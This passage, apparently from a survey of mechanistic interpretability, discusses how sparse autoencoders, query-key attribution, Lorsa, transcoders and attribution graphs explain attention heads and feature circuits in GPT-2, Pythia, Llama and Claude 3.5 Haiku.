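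The evidence doesn't fully support Kissane and colleagues' claim that the signal depends solely on position relative to "and". The token signal, which identifies the repeated name, can't explain most of the 43% that remained after the change to "alongside", because the altered prompts in the first row also lacked the right token signal (their names were different) and lowered the result by only 7 points. The heads apparently retain some information about position when "and" is missing. The figure is higher for "plus", so words with a similar role seem able to partly replace "and".

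Ge and colleagues trained their own autoencoders and also found latents related to "and" in this circuit. They noticed that GPT-2 uses somewhat different mechanisms for the two name orders, which earlier studies had not separated. Their method removes the error terms before tracing contributions, so their circuits cover only what the latents account for.

### Where the dictionaries fell short

These dictionaries could not explain the whole circuit. Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its reconstruction, this time leaving out the error. The logit difference stayed about normal for layers 1 to 6, dropped noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8, and rose for the later layers. The model's predictions over all tokens also changed a good deal in the later layers, so the rise does not indicate an improvement. They suspected that the late dictionaries lacked latents for the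 negative name movers, whose absence would raise the logit of the right name.

The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so latents still did not reliably explain two of the circuit's main steps. One possible reason is that the middle layers use general features such as "this token is a repeat", while the later ones need a separate feature for each name. Individual names are rare in the training text, so an autoencoder has few examples to learn them from.

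Finding latents for individual names does not complete the explanation either. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's residual stream at the last token of indirect object prompts, and picked fifteen latents that were much more active for one name than for others. Ablating them lowered the logit difference, as expected, by about 0.7 from its normal 3.73. But with all fifteen ablated at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. More selective latents also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56). The study used only 16 names, so the correlation is uncertain, but it is a good reason to select latents by ablation, as in the search for the positional signal, rather than by how well their activity fits a label.

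### A comparison with supervised dictionaries

Because researchers know which variables the indirect object circuit uses, they can build a dictionary for it by hand and see how close an autoencoder comes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximate an activation $a$ as the overall average plus one vector for each attribute:

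$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. Computing it requires labelled prompts but no training. If the activations contain no linear information about an attribute, the vectors for its values shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

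They compared this supervised dictionary with two kinds of autoencoder, one trained only on indirect object prompts and the other on general web text. They tested groups of heads at several stages of the circuit.

| Test | What they changed | Trained on the task | Trained on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Replaced activations with reconstructions | Good | Poor |
| Necessity | Replaced activations with their average plus the error | Good | Poor |
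| Editing | Removed one latent and added another to change one attribute | Basic design poor, Gated and TopK close to the supervised dictionary | Basic design even worse |

The necessity test checks whether the error contains anything the task needs. If it does, the model will do better with the average plus the error than with the average alone.

The goal of an edit might be to change the indirect object from John to Mary inside the model and leave the other two attributes alone. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does when given the real activation from a prompt with Mary. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could pass this test without separating the attributes, because swapping a single latent would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction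 each edit removed.

TopK autoencoders came closest to the supervised dictionary, especially when the procedure could choose whichever latents worked best for each edit. Choosing latents by how well they matched the attribute was less successful. Freezing an autoencoder's decoder at its random starting values, as a control, made editing significantly worse, so the learned directions matter on this task.

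These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The successful autoencoders were trained only on indirect object prompts, and the TopK version had exactly three active latents per activation, to match the three attributes. A researcher who knows that much about a task could build the supervised dictionary instead. The poor results from autoencoders trained on general text are more relevant to unfamiliar behaviours, though the editing results reported for them come from the basic design, and a newer one might perform differently.

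A supervised dictionary can also contain only the attributes its builder thought of. In the standard prompts, the second name always follows "and", so the attribute "which name comes first" fits the data perfectly and gives no reason to suspect that "and" matters. The latents were learned from general text, where repeated words occur in many other arrangements, and the role of "and" was immediately clear from the examples that activated them. An autoencoder with poor reconstructions can therefore be more useful for finding a hypothesis than a supervised dictionary with good ones.

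### Rules and smaller heads

The examples that activate a latent can't show what keeps it inactive. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead try to derive explicit rules from GPT-2 Small's weights. Unlike Kissane and colleagues, they trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 latents for each head. They describe each output latent in terms of pairs of input latents, one at an earlier token and one at the current token.

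The simplest rule is a skip-gram. For example, a latent is active when the current token is "then" and "If" appears anywhere earlier. Around 100 such token pairs were enough to describe most latents well, though latents in later layers needed more pairs and fit the rules less closely. The test compared each latent's strongest examples with random text, so overly broad rules are easy to miss.

Absence rules describe what switches a latent off. One latent is active on "com" at the end of a web address because the head attends to the earlier "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, the head attends to that instead, and because "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the latent, the latent stays off. Someone reading only the top examples would label it "end of a web address" and wrongly expect it to be active on Twitter links. Absorption can produce the same pattern of activity, but here the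 cause is the attention head. More than a quarter of the latents in the first layer had a possible distractor like "twitter". When Friedman and colleagues inserted distractors into real examples, activity fell further with each copy. They also found a few counting rules, including a latent that is more active the more often "games" has appeared.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduce Lorsa, a method that replaces the attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Each small head writes along a single direction, like a latent, and only a few are active on any token. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. About a quarter of the small heads correspond to work that several original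 heads share, which supports training on all heads together.

Machine-written labels fitted Lorsa's heads about as well as they fitted autoencoder latents. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in the rest. Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces, but each small head has its own attention pattern (though groups of heads share query and key weights), so a researcher can examine which positions it reads from as well as what it writes.

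An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows how fine-grained these units can be. When the prompt is "36+62=", three small heads carry information about the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

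## Explaining where attention heads look

A head's output latents describe what it writes but not why it attended to one token instead of another. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B". A latent in the attention output may promote "B", and direct feature attribution may trace its activity to the "B" in the list of options. The trace would look the same whether the heads attended to that option because it was correct or because it was in the middle. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say their biggest remaining question about attention is why heads attend where they do.

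By design, many methods for tracing circuits of latents don't explain why attention heads look where they do. They hold a prompt's attention patterns fixed, which makes the attention layers linear and one latent's effect on another easy to calculate. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, freezes attention patterns, ReLUs and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt.

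On some prompts, freezing the attention patterns omits the most important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier Anthropic analysis with frozen attention patterns found a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this shows only that the model attended to "Sally", when the interesting question is why.

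### The score as a sum over pairs of latents

A head's score for two positions, before the softmax, is linear in the activation at each of them. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position (the query side) and $x_j$ for the residual stream at a position the head could read from (the key side). An autoencoder trained on the residual stream rewrites each as a sum of latent directions, a constant background and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

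$$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_c f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\; d_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms with a background or an error}$$

Each pair of latents contributes to the attention score the query-side latent's activity times the key-side latent's activity times a weight that depends only on the head's matrices and the two latents' directions. If a "yellow" latent is active at 2 on the query side, a "banana" latent is active at 3 on the key side, and the head's weight for that pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A negative weight would lower the score and make the head less likely to attend to the key position.

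With 20 active latents on each side, there are 400 pairs of latents for one head and one pair of positions. Adding the background and the error brings each side to 22 components, so the full sum has 484 terms, 84 of which involve a background or an error. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest.

Errors matter more for attention scores than for reconstructions because they affect both the query and the key. In the simplest case, if the latents account for 80% of a head's input at each position, pairs of latents account for only 64% of the score (0.8 × 0.8).

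### Normalisation, position and softmax

Most models normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys, dividing each activation by a measure of its overall size. That size depends on everything active at the token, so the contributions no longer add up independently. Kamath and colleagues treat the normalisation as a fixed linear step on the prompt under study. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses no prompt, so it normalises each latent's direction separately, which only approximates what the model does. It then projects the directions through the next layer's query and key matrices to find latents that could affect attention. By this measure, participation in attention was highest in the middle layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

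Position encoding adds a second complication. GPT-2's residual stream contains position information, but many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The weight for a pair of latents then varies with the distance between the two tokens. The sum still holds for any two positions, but a term that is large at a distance of 3 tokens may be small at a distance of 300.

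The softmax is the hardest to deal with because it makes positions compete. Suppose a head scores only two positions. One pair of latents adds 4 to both scores, and another adds 2 to the first score alone. The scores are then 6 and 4, and the first position gets 88% of the attention. Ranking the pairs by size would put the first pair on top, although removing its contribution from both scores wouldn't change the attention. An explanation therefore has to compare positions, including those that received little attention. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that reduced attention to a token.

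### Query-key attribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ge and colleagues had already used latents to decompose query-key interactions in 2024, and Friedman and colleagues did so a few months after Kamath and colleagues. It is hard to know which heads and positions to examine. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and a 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions. With 400 pairs of latents for each head and pair of positions, there are about 290 million terms.

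Kamath and colleagues narrow the search by starting from a connection between two latents that matters for the output and calculating how much each head contributes to it. For a source latent $s$ at position $j$ and a target latent $t$ at position $i$ one layer later, the contribution of head $h$, which they call its head loading, is

$$f_s\, f_t \left(d_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

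where $A^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. They then decompose the scores of the heads with the largest loadings.

This requires a dictionary for the residual stream at every layer, since the formula covers only one layer at a time. At each layer, information can pass through any of the heads or skip them all, so in a model with 12 heads per layer it could take $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion, between latents ten layers apart. When going layer by layer, however, connections through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

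In the clearest example, Haiku must answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question, as one would expect. The "Yes" came from a latent for plausible properties of things, and the "No" from a latent for discordant statements. Both received strong input from broadly similar latents on the word "banana", so this input did not explain why one became active and not the other.

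The two cases differed in which heads carried the connection. A set named concordance heads carried it when the colour was yellow, and a different set, named discordance heads, carried it when the colour was red. Query-key attribution showed that yellow on the query side and banana on the key side raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana did the reverse. The comparison therefore takes place in the heads' query-key matrices, with no separate step that works out the right colour.

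To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed only the query input to these heads, weakening a "yellow" latent and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The evidence is strong for these prompts, but nobody has established how many other kinds of statement the heads can check.

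An attention score can also combine several independent matches. When Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a "Mary" latent on the query side pairs with a latent for "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and latents for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The query-side background also pairs with general name latents, so these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

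Two results show the limits of the method. In the multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" latent there, but error terms kept them from fully tracing how the model computed that latent. In the "Aunt Sally" case, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to stop the copying. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, because intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

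### From single examples to a general rule

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that runs the same attribution on many texts, and used it to explain some attention that the tokens alone could not. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The pair of latents that contributed most was an Ivory Coast latent on the query side and a Zambia latent on the key side. An earlier head had written the Zambia latent at the "a", based on the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to connect places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time.

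But attributions on individual examples can suggest the wrong rule. Haiku's tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The attributions paired a latent for "1" with latents for the three-digit endings, which suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then tried each of these years in a fixed prompt and found strong attention only up to 1986. A proposed rule therefore needs testing on inputs chosen to break it.

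### Sparse replacements for attention layers

When several heads share a job, each head's attention scores also reflect its other jobs, so decomposing the scores one head at a time can mislead. Lorsa, a method by He and colleagues, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small ones and is meant to give each job its own attention pattern. In Pythia-160M, one of these small heads copies only the word "you" by induction, a job that two of the original heads share almost equally. Its scores depend mainly on latents for the current token, such as "thank", on the query side, and on latents for "the previous token is 'thank'" and "the current token is 'you'" on the key side.

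Explaining where the small heads look still requires a pairwise decomposition, because only their outputs are simple. He and colleagues also tried giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, but accuracy dropped sharply. They therefore kept all 64 dimensions and let each group of 64 small heads share one set of query and key weights. In Pythia-160M this gives 96 sets per layer, up from 12 in the original model. By 2026 Neuronpedia could draw circuits for Qwen3-1.7B that include Lorsa heads and list the main pairs of query and key latents for each.

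A replacement can also reach the same result as the original in a different way. Lorsa's training compares only the layer's outputs, so a small head's attention pattern need not match any pattern in the original model. Luger and colleagues add that giving each unit a single output direction splits general behaviours into many pieces. A head that can copy any word, for example, becomes separate units for "you", surnames, and so on.

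It is also unclear how often heads share a job. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose units move information using weighted mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each unit to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. That supports sharing, as does He and colleagues' estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa's units span several heads. However, Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

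### Query-key transcoders

The pairwise sum uses latents from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the residual stream. A query-key transcoder would learn latents that predict the attention pattern from the queries and keys. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* explains why training ordinary autoencoders separately on the queries and keys would not be enough. They would not show which query latents interact with which key latents. They would also use capacity to represent differences between low attention scores, even though the softmax turns those scores into weights near zero.

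Jermyn and colleagues tried a design of this kind, which they call QK diagonalization. It has one encoder for queries and another for keys, and each query latent can interact only with the key latent that has the same number:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \sum_m g_m(q_i)\, h_m(k_j)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key, and $g_m$ and $h_m$ are the activities of the $m$-th latent on each side. Training applies a softmax to these scores and penalises the difference from the head's real attention pattern. It also penalises the number and strength of active latents. With 20 active pairs, an explanation would have 20 terms instead of 400.

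In early experiments with one direction per latent, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active latents well below the head's dimension. Around a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more latents did not help. Many induction latents were interpretable, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. The researchers suspected that attention patterns can't be built from a reasonable number of such simple pairs of directions, and moved on to latents with several dimensions each.

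### Methods without an autoencoder

If a researcher already suspects which property a head matches on, there is a cheaper test. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that have the property with keys that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\, k_+^T\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\, k_-^T\right]$$

In one experiment, the prompt to Llama 3.1 8B contained a list of items followed by a request for one category, such as fruits. Here $q$ is the query at the last token, $k_+$ is the key of a fruit, and $k_-$ is the key of an item that isn't a fruit. Subtracting removes what the two kinds of key have in common. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by importance, then shows which directions in the queries and keys produce the match and how many are needed.

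Each of the five categories tested needed only one pair of directions. Swapping this five-dimensional part of the keys between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much more attention from one to the other than swapping a random five-dimensional part, but it did not move all of the attention.

Lee and colleagues also tested a task in which a model reads sentences such as "the jam is in box Z" and is asked which box holds an object. They separated a two- or three-dimensional signal for the object's place in the order from a nine- or ten-dimensional signal for the word itself. Swapping both moved most of the attention. The method also measures how much of a score the named properties leave unexplained. But it can only test properties that someone has already thought of, so it would not have revealed the role of "and" in the indirect object circuit.

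Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, need no such guess. They apply a singular value decomposition directly to the head's query-key matrix, which turns the score into

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are paired directions and $\sigma_k$ is their strength. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 of these terms. Franco and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a head trained to attend when one particular pair of features is present ends up with singular vectors along those features. In a toy model with 100 features, the vectors aligned with all 20 pairs that mattered to the head.

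Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that a few terms account for most of the attention. To allow for the softmax, they decomposed the difference between one position's score and the average score of the others. For heads in the indirect object circuit of Pythia-160M, one to four terms were usually enough to reach this difference. That count can be too low because other large terms may cancel out. But a separate measure that ignores sign also showed the scores becoming sparser during training. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random. This is reasonable evidence that the singular vectors are special directions, but it doesn't show what they mean. They must also be at right angles, so a head that responds to more than 64 features can't have one for each.

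### Training the model to attend to less

The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary head reads a little from every earlier token. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) prevent this by multiplying each attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and key. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss at a chosen target.

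| | Ordinary model | After sparse post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: loss | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| GPT-2: share of attention connections in use | all | 0.22% |
| GPT-2: heads needed to explain 90% of a copying task | 61 | 9 |
| OLMo-7B: loss | 2.25 | about 2.29 |
| OLMo-7B: share of attention connections in use | all | 0.44% |

Having fewer connections also simplified explanations in terms of latents. Across ten circuits in GPT-2, Draye and colleagues found that accounting for 90% of the attribution between two latents took on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the ordinary one. The calculation for each circuit took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero and can be skipped.

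On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the ordinary model. The heads' keys depended mainly on latents for "opposite" and "large", and their queries on latents for bracketed tokens. This only partly matches the results for Haiku, although Draye and colleagues see the two as agreeing. When Haiku completed a French version of the task, weakening the "opposite" latents on the query side had the largest effect.

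The main objection is that the method explains a sparse, retrained model rather than the original. Draye and colleagues added a training term that keeps the two models' outputs close, but models can produce the same outputs through different computations. The method is therefore more useful to someone who can deploy the sparse model than to someone who has to explain an existing one.

Only query-key attribution has results from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the published cases cover few prompts and heads. Lee and colleagues tested contrastive covariances on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of the base version. Draye and colleagues found smaller circuits of heads in OLMo-7B too, but the 16.1-fold and 3.4-fold reductions come from GPT-2 alone, because training the dictionaries for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute. The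 singular-vector evidence comes from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

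## Tracing feature circuits across layers

Latents can explain what one attention layer writes or why one head attends to a token, but most of a model's answers depend on many such steps in sequence. Researchers trace these steps by building feature circuits, whose nodes are latents instead of whole heads or layers. They can leave the model as it is and estimate how much each latent affects the output, or replace the MLP layers with sparse networks whose connections are easier to read.

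### Estimating the effect of a latent

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated effects in Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each has 32,768 latents, so the 18 dictionaries contain about 590,000 between them. The autoencoders miss 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and the method keeps each of these errors as a node in its own right. It has five steps:

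1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record every latent's activity and every error.
3. Estimate how much the score on one prompt would change if a single latent took its value from the other prompt.
4. Average the estimates over many pairs, and keep only the latents and errors whose effect exceeds a threshold.
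5. Estimate the effect of each connection between the remaining nodes, and prune the connections in the same way.

Step 3 uses a gradient in place of activation patching. If $m$ is the score and $f_i$ is the latent's activity,

$$\text{effect of latent } i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{\text{other}} - f_i\right)$$

Suppose the score on "The teacher" is −3, so the model strongly prefers "is". A latent for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on this prompt and 4 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 0.5. The estimated effect is 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2, so patching in the latent's value from "The teachers" should raise the score from −3 to −1.

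The estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.5 as the activity rises. If the gradient falls steadily to 0.1, its average is 0.3 and the real effect is only 1.2. Marks and colleagues therefore measured the gradient at ten points between the two activity values and averaged the results. The single-gradient estimate was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

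The effect of a connection is calculated the same way. If an earlier latent changes by 2, each unit of that change raises the plural latent by 1.5, and each unit of the plural latent raises the score by 0.5, then the connection's effect on the score is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. If some of that effect travels through a third node between them, that part has to be subtracted so that it isn't counted twice.

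### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the model has to match a verb to its subject. The hardest kinds put other nouns in between, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and compared the average score with two reference points:

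$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

In circuits built from autoencoder latents, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Circuits built from neurons by the same method needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. The comparison somewhat favors the latents, because a single error node holds everything the autoencoder missed at that place, far more than one neuron can hold. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs moderately harmed the model, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted it. Faithfulness was measured only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier nodes mostly respond to particular words and would not carry over to the test sentences.

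The completeness test is more convincing. It ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, which should then fail at the task if the circuit is complete. Ablating a few latents destroyed the model's performance, even with every error left in place, while it took ablating hundreds of neurons to do the same damage.

Raising the threshold reduced the circuit for sentences with a relative clause to 86 nodes, which is small enough to read. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and carry the subject's number across it. Much of the same circuit handles prepositional phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". However, the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. Shi and colleagues point out that the circuit people interpreted is much less faithful than the larger ones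 in the main comparison, and that it still depends on error nodes nobody has interpreted.

### Removing a spurious cue

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched gender far more often than profession.

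Their repair method, SHIFT, first found 67 latents that contribute to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. A person read the texts that activated each latent and the tokens it affected, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women. The researchers set these 55 to zero, and in a second version also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

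| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

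A classifier that ignores gender should agree with it 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence without any balanced labels. It did at least as well as choosing latents with those labels. The neurons had the benefit of balanced labels and still did much worse. (Marks and colleagues gave up on judging neurons by hand because almost none were readable.)

SHIFT's success is good evidence that latents are useful units for a person to inspect and edit, but it doesn't test the connections between them, because SHIFT uses only the list of latents. SHIFT also worked on a cue that any reader would recognise as irrelevant, and a subtler cue would be harder to spot.

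### A failed replication

A later project tried the method on GPT-2 Small, where the connections were the weak point. David, who reported the results on the forum LessWrong, wanted circuits that would explain, step by step, why the model predicts a particular token in ordinary text. For each of five prompts, the project took the latent with the largest estimated effect on the output and checked which tokens that latent promoted.

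Only two of the five latents matched the model's top prediction. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The connections from earlier latents explained nothing for either. The strongest inputs to each were two latents with no clear meaning and the same latent for casual exclamations.

David concluded that each autoencoder approximates the model at one place, and that these local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation. A full explanation would probably require something that approximates several layers at once.

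Five prompts are a small sample, and the standard was strict. One of the three failures, on a prompt about basketball that ends in "Michael", was a latent for surnames that follow "Michael", which is arguably close to a success. The project also used single prompts, where a latent can matter for any reason, while the agreement experiments used pairs that differ only in grammatical number. But these differences don't explain the unreadable connections. David's diagnosis is plausible but untested, since it rests on Anthropic's success with another method on another model.

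### Why MLP layers block tracing

One obstacle is the MLP layer that often lies between two latents. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activities of two earlier latents. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $b$ is 0, but raises the neuron's output by 1 when $b$ is 1. The connection from $a$ therefore has no fixed strength, and a gradient measured on one prompt may be wrong for another. In a real MLP, a latent's effect passes through a very large number of such neurons.

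Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP instead of describing its output. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The nonlinearity now sits inside each latent, and everything between one transcoder's output and a later one's input is addition. If latent $i$ writes along direction $d_i$ and a later latent $j$ detects along $w_j$, the contribution of $i$ to the score of $j$ at the same token is

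$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

Only $f_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.6, latent $i$ contributes 1.2 when its activity is 2 and 3 when its activity is 5. If an attention head carries the information from another token, the formula also includes the head's attention weight and its output-value matrix.

Because the second factor comes from the weights alone, researchers can learn something about a latent without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a latent's detection vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. For one latent, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so it apparently detects Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

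Transcoder latents are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, raters found 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents interpretable. Transcoders also balanced sparsity and accuracy at least as well as autoencoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *DifFRACT* (2026) reports similar results for an image-generating model.

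The weights can mislead when read alone. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found strong connections between latents that are never active together, so these connections have no effect. The researchers had to weight connections by how often both latents are active before most of the strongest ones made sense.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Models often build up or repeat the same information over several layers, so a separate transcoder for each layer produces long chains of near-duplicate latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen.

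They replaced these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is a sum over all layers up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*. Because the model has 36 layers, the transcoder needs 666 decoder matrices. With 32,768 latents per layer, these matrices have about 89 billion entries in total, roughly eleven times the number of parameters in the language model.

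If researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues' best version for an 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. The resulting model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt.

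Researchers then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. Each edge's strength is the source's activity multiplied by its total weight on the target, and the strengths of the edges into a latent add up to its score before the threshold. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then group similar latents by hand, such as three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

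Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents rather than errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to errors. Suppose the output depends on one latent, which depends on another, which depends on a token, and the output and both latents each get 10% of their input from errors. The completeness score is then 0.9, and the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

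Long chains therefore lower the replacement score even if each step is equally good. This probably explains much of cross-layer transcoders' advantage. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 on replacement and the per-layer version 0.37, but their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its best-known attribution graph, which is also the best known in the field, is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

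In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals. These two paths meet at latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

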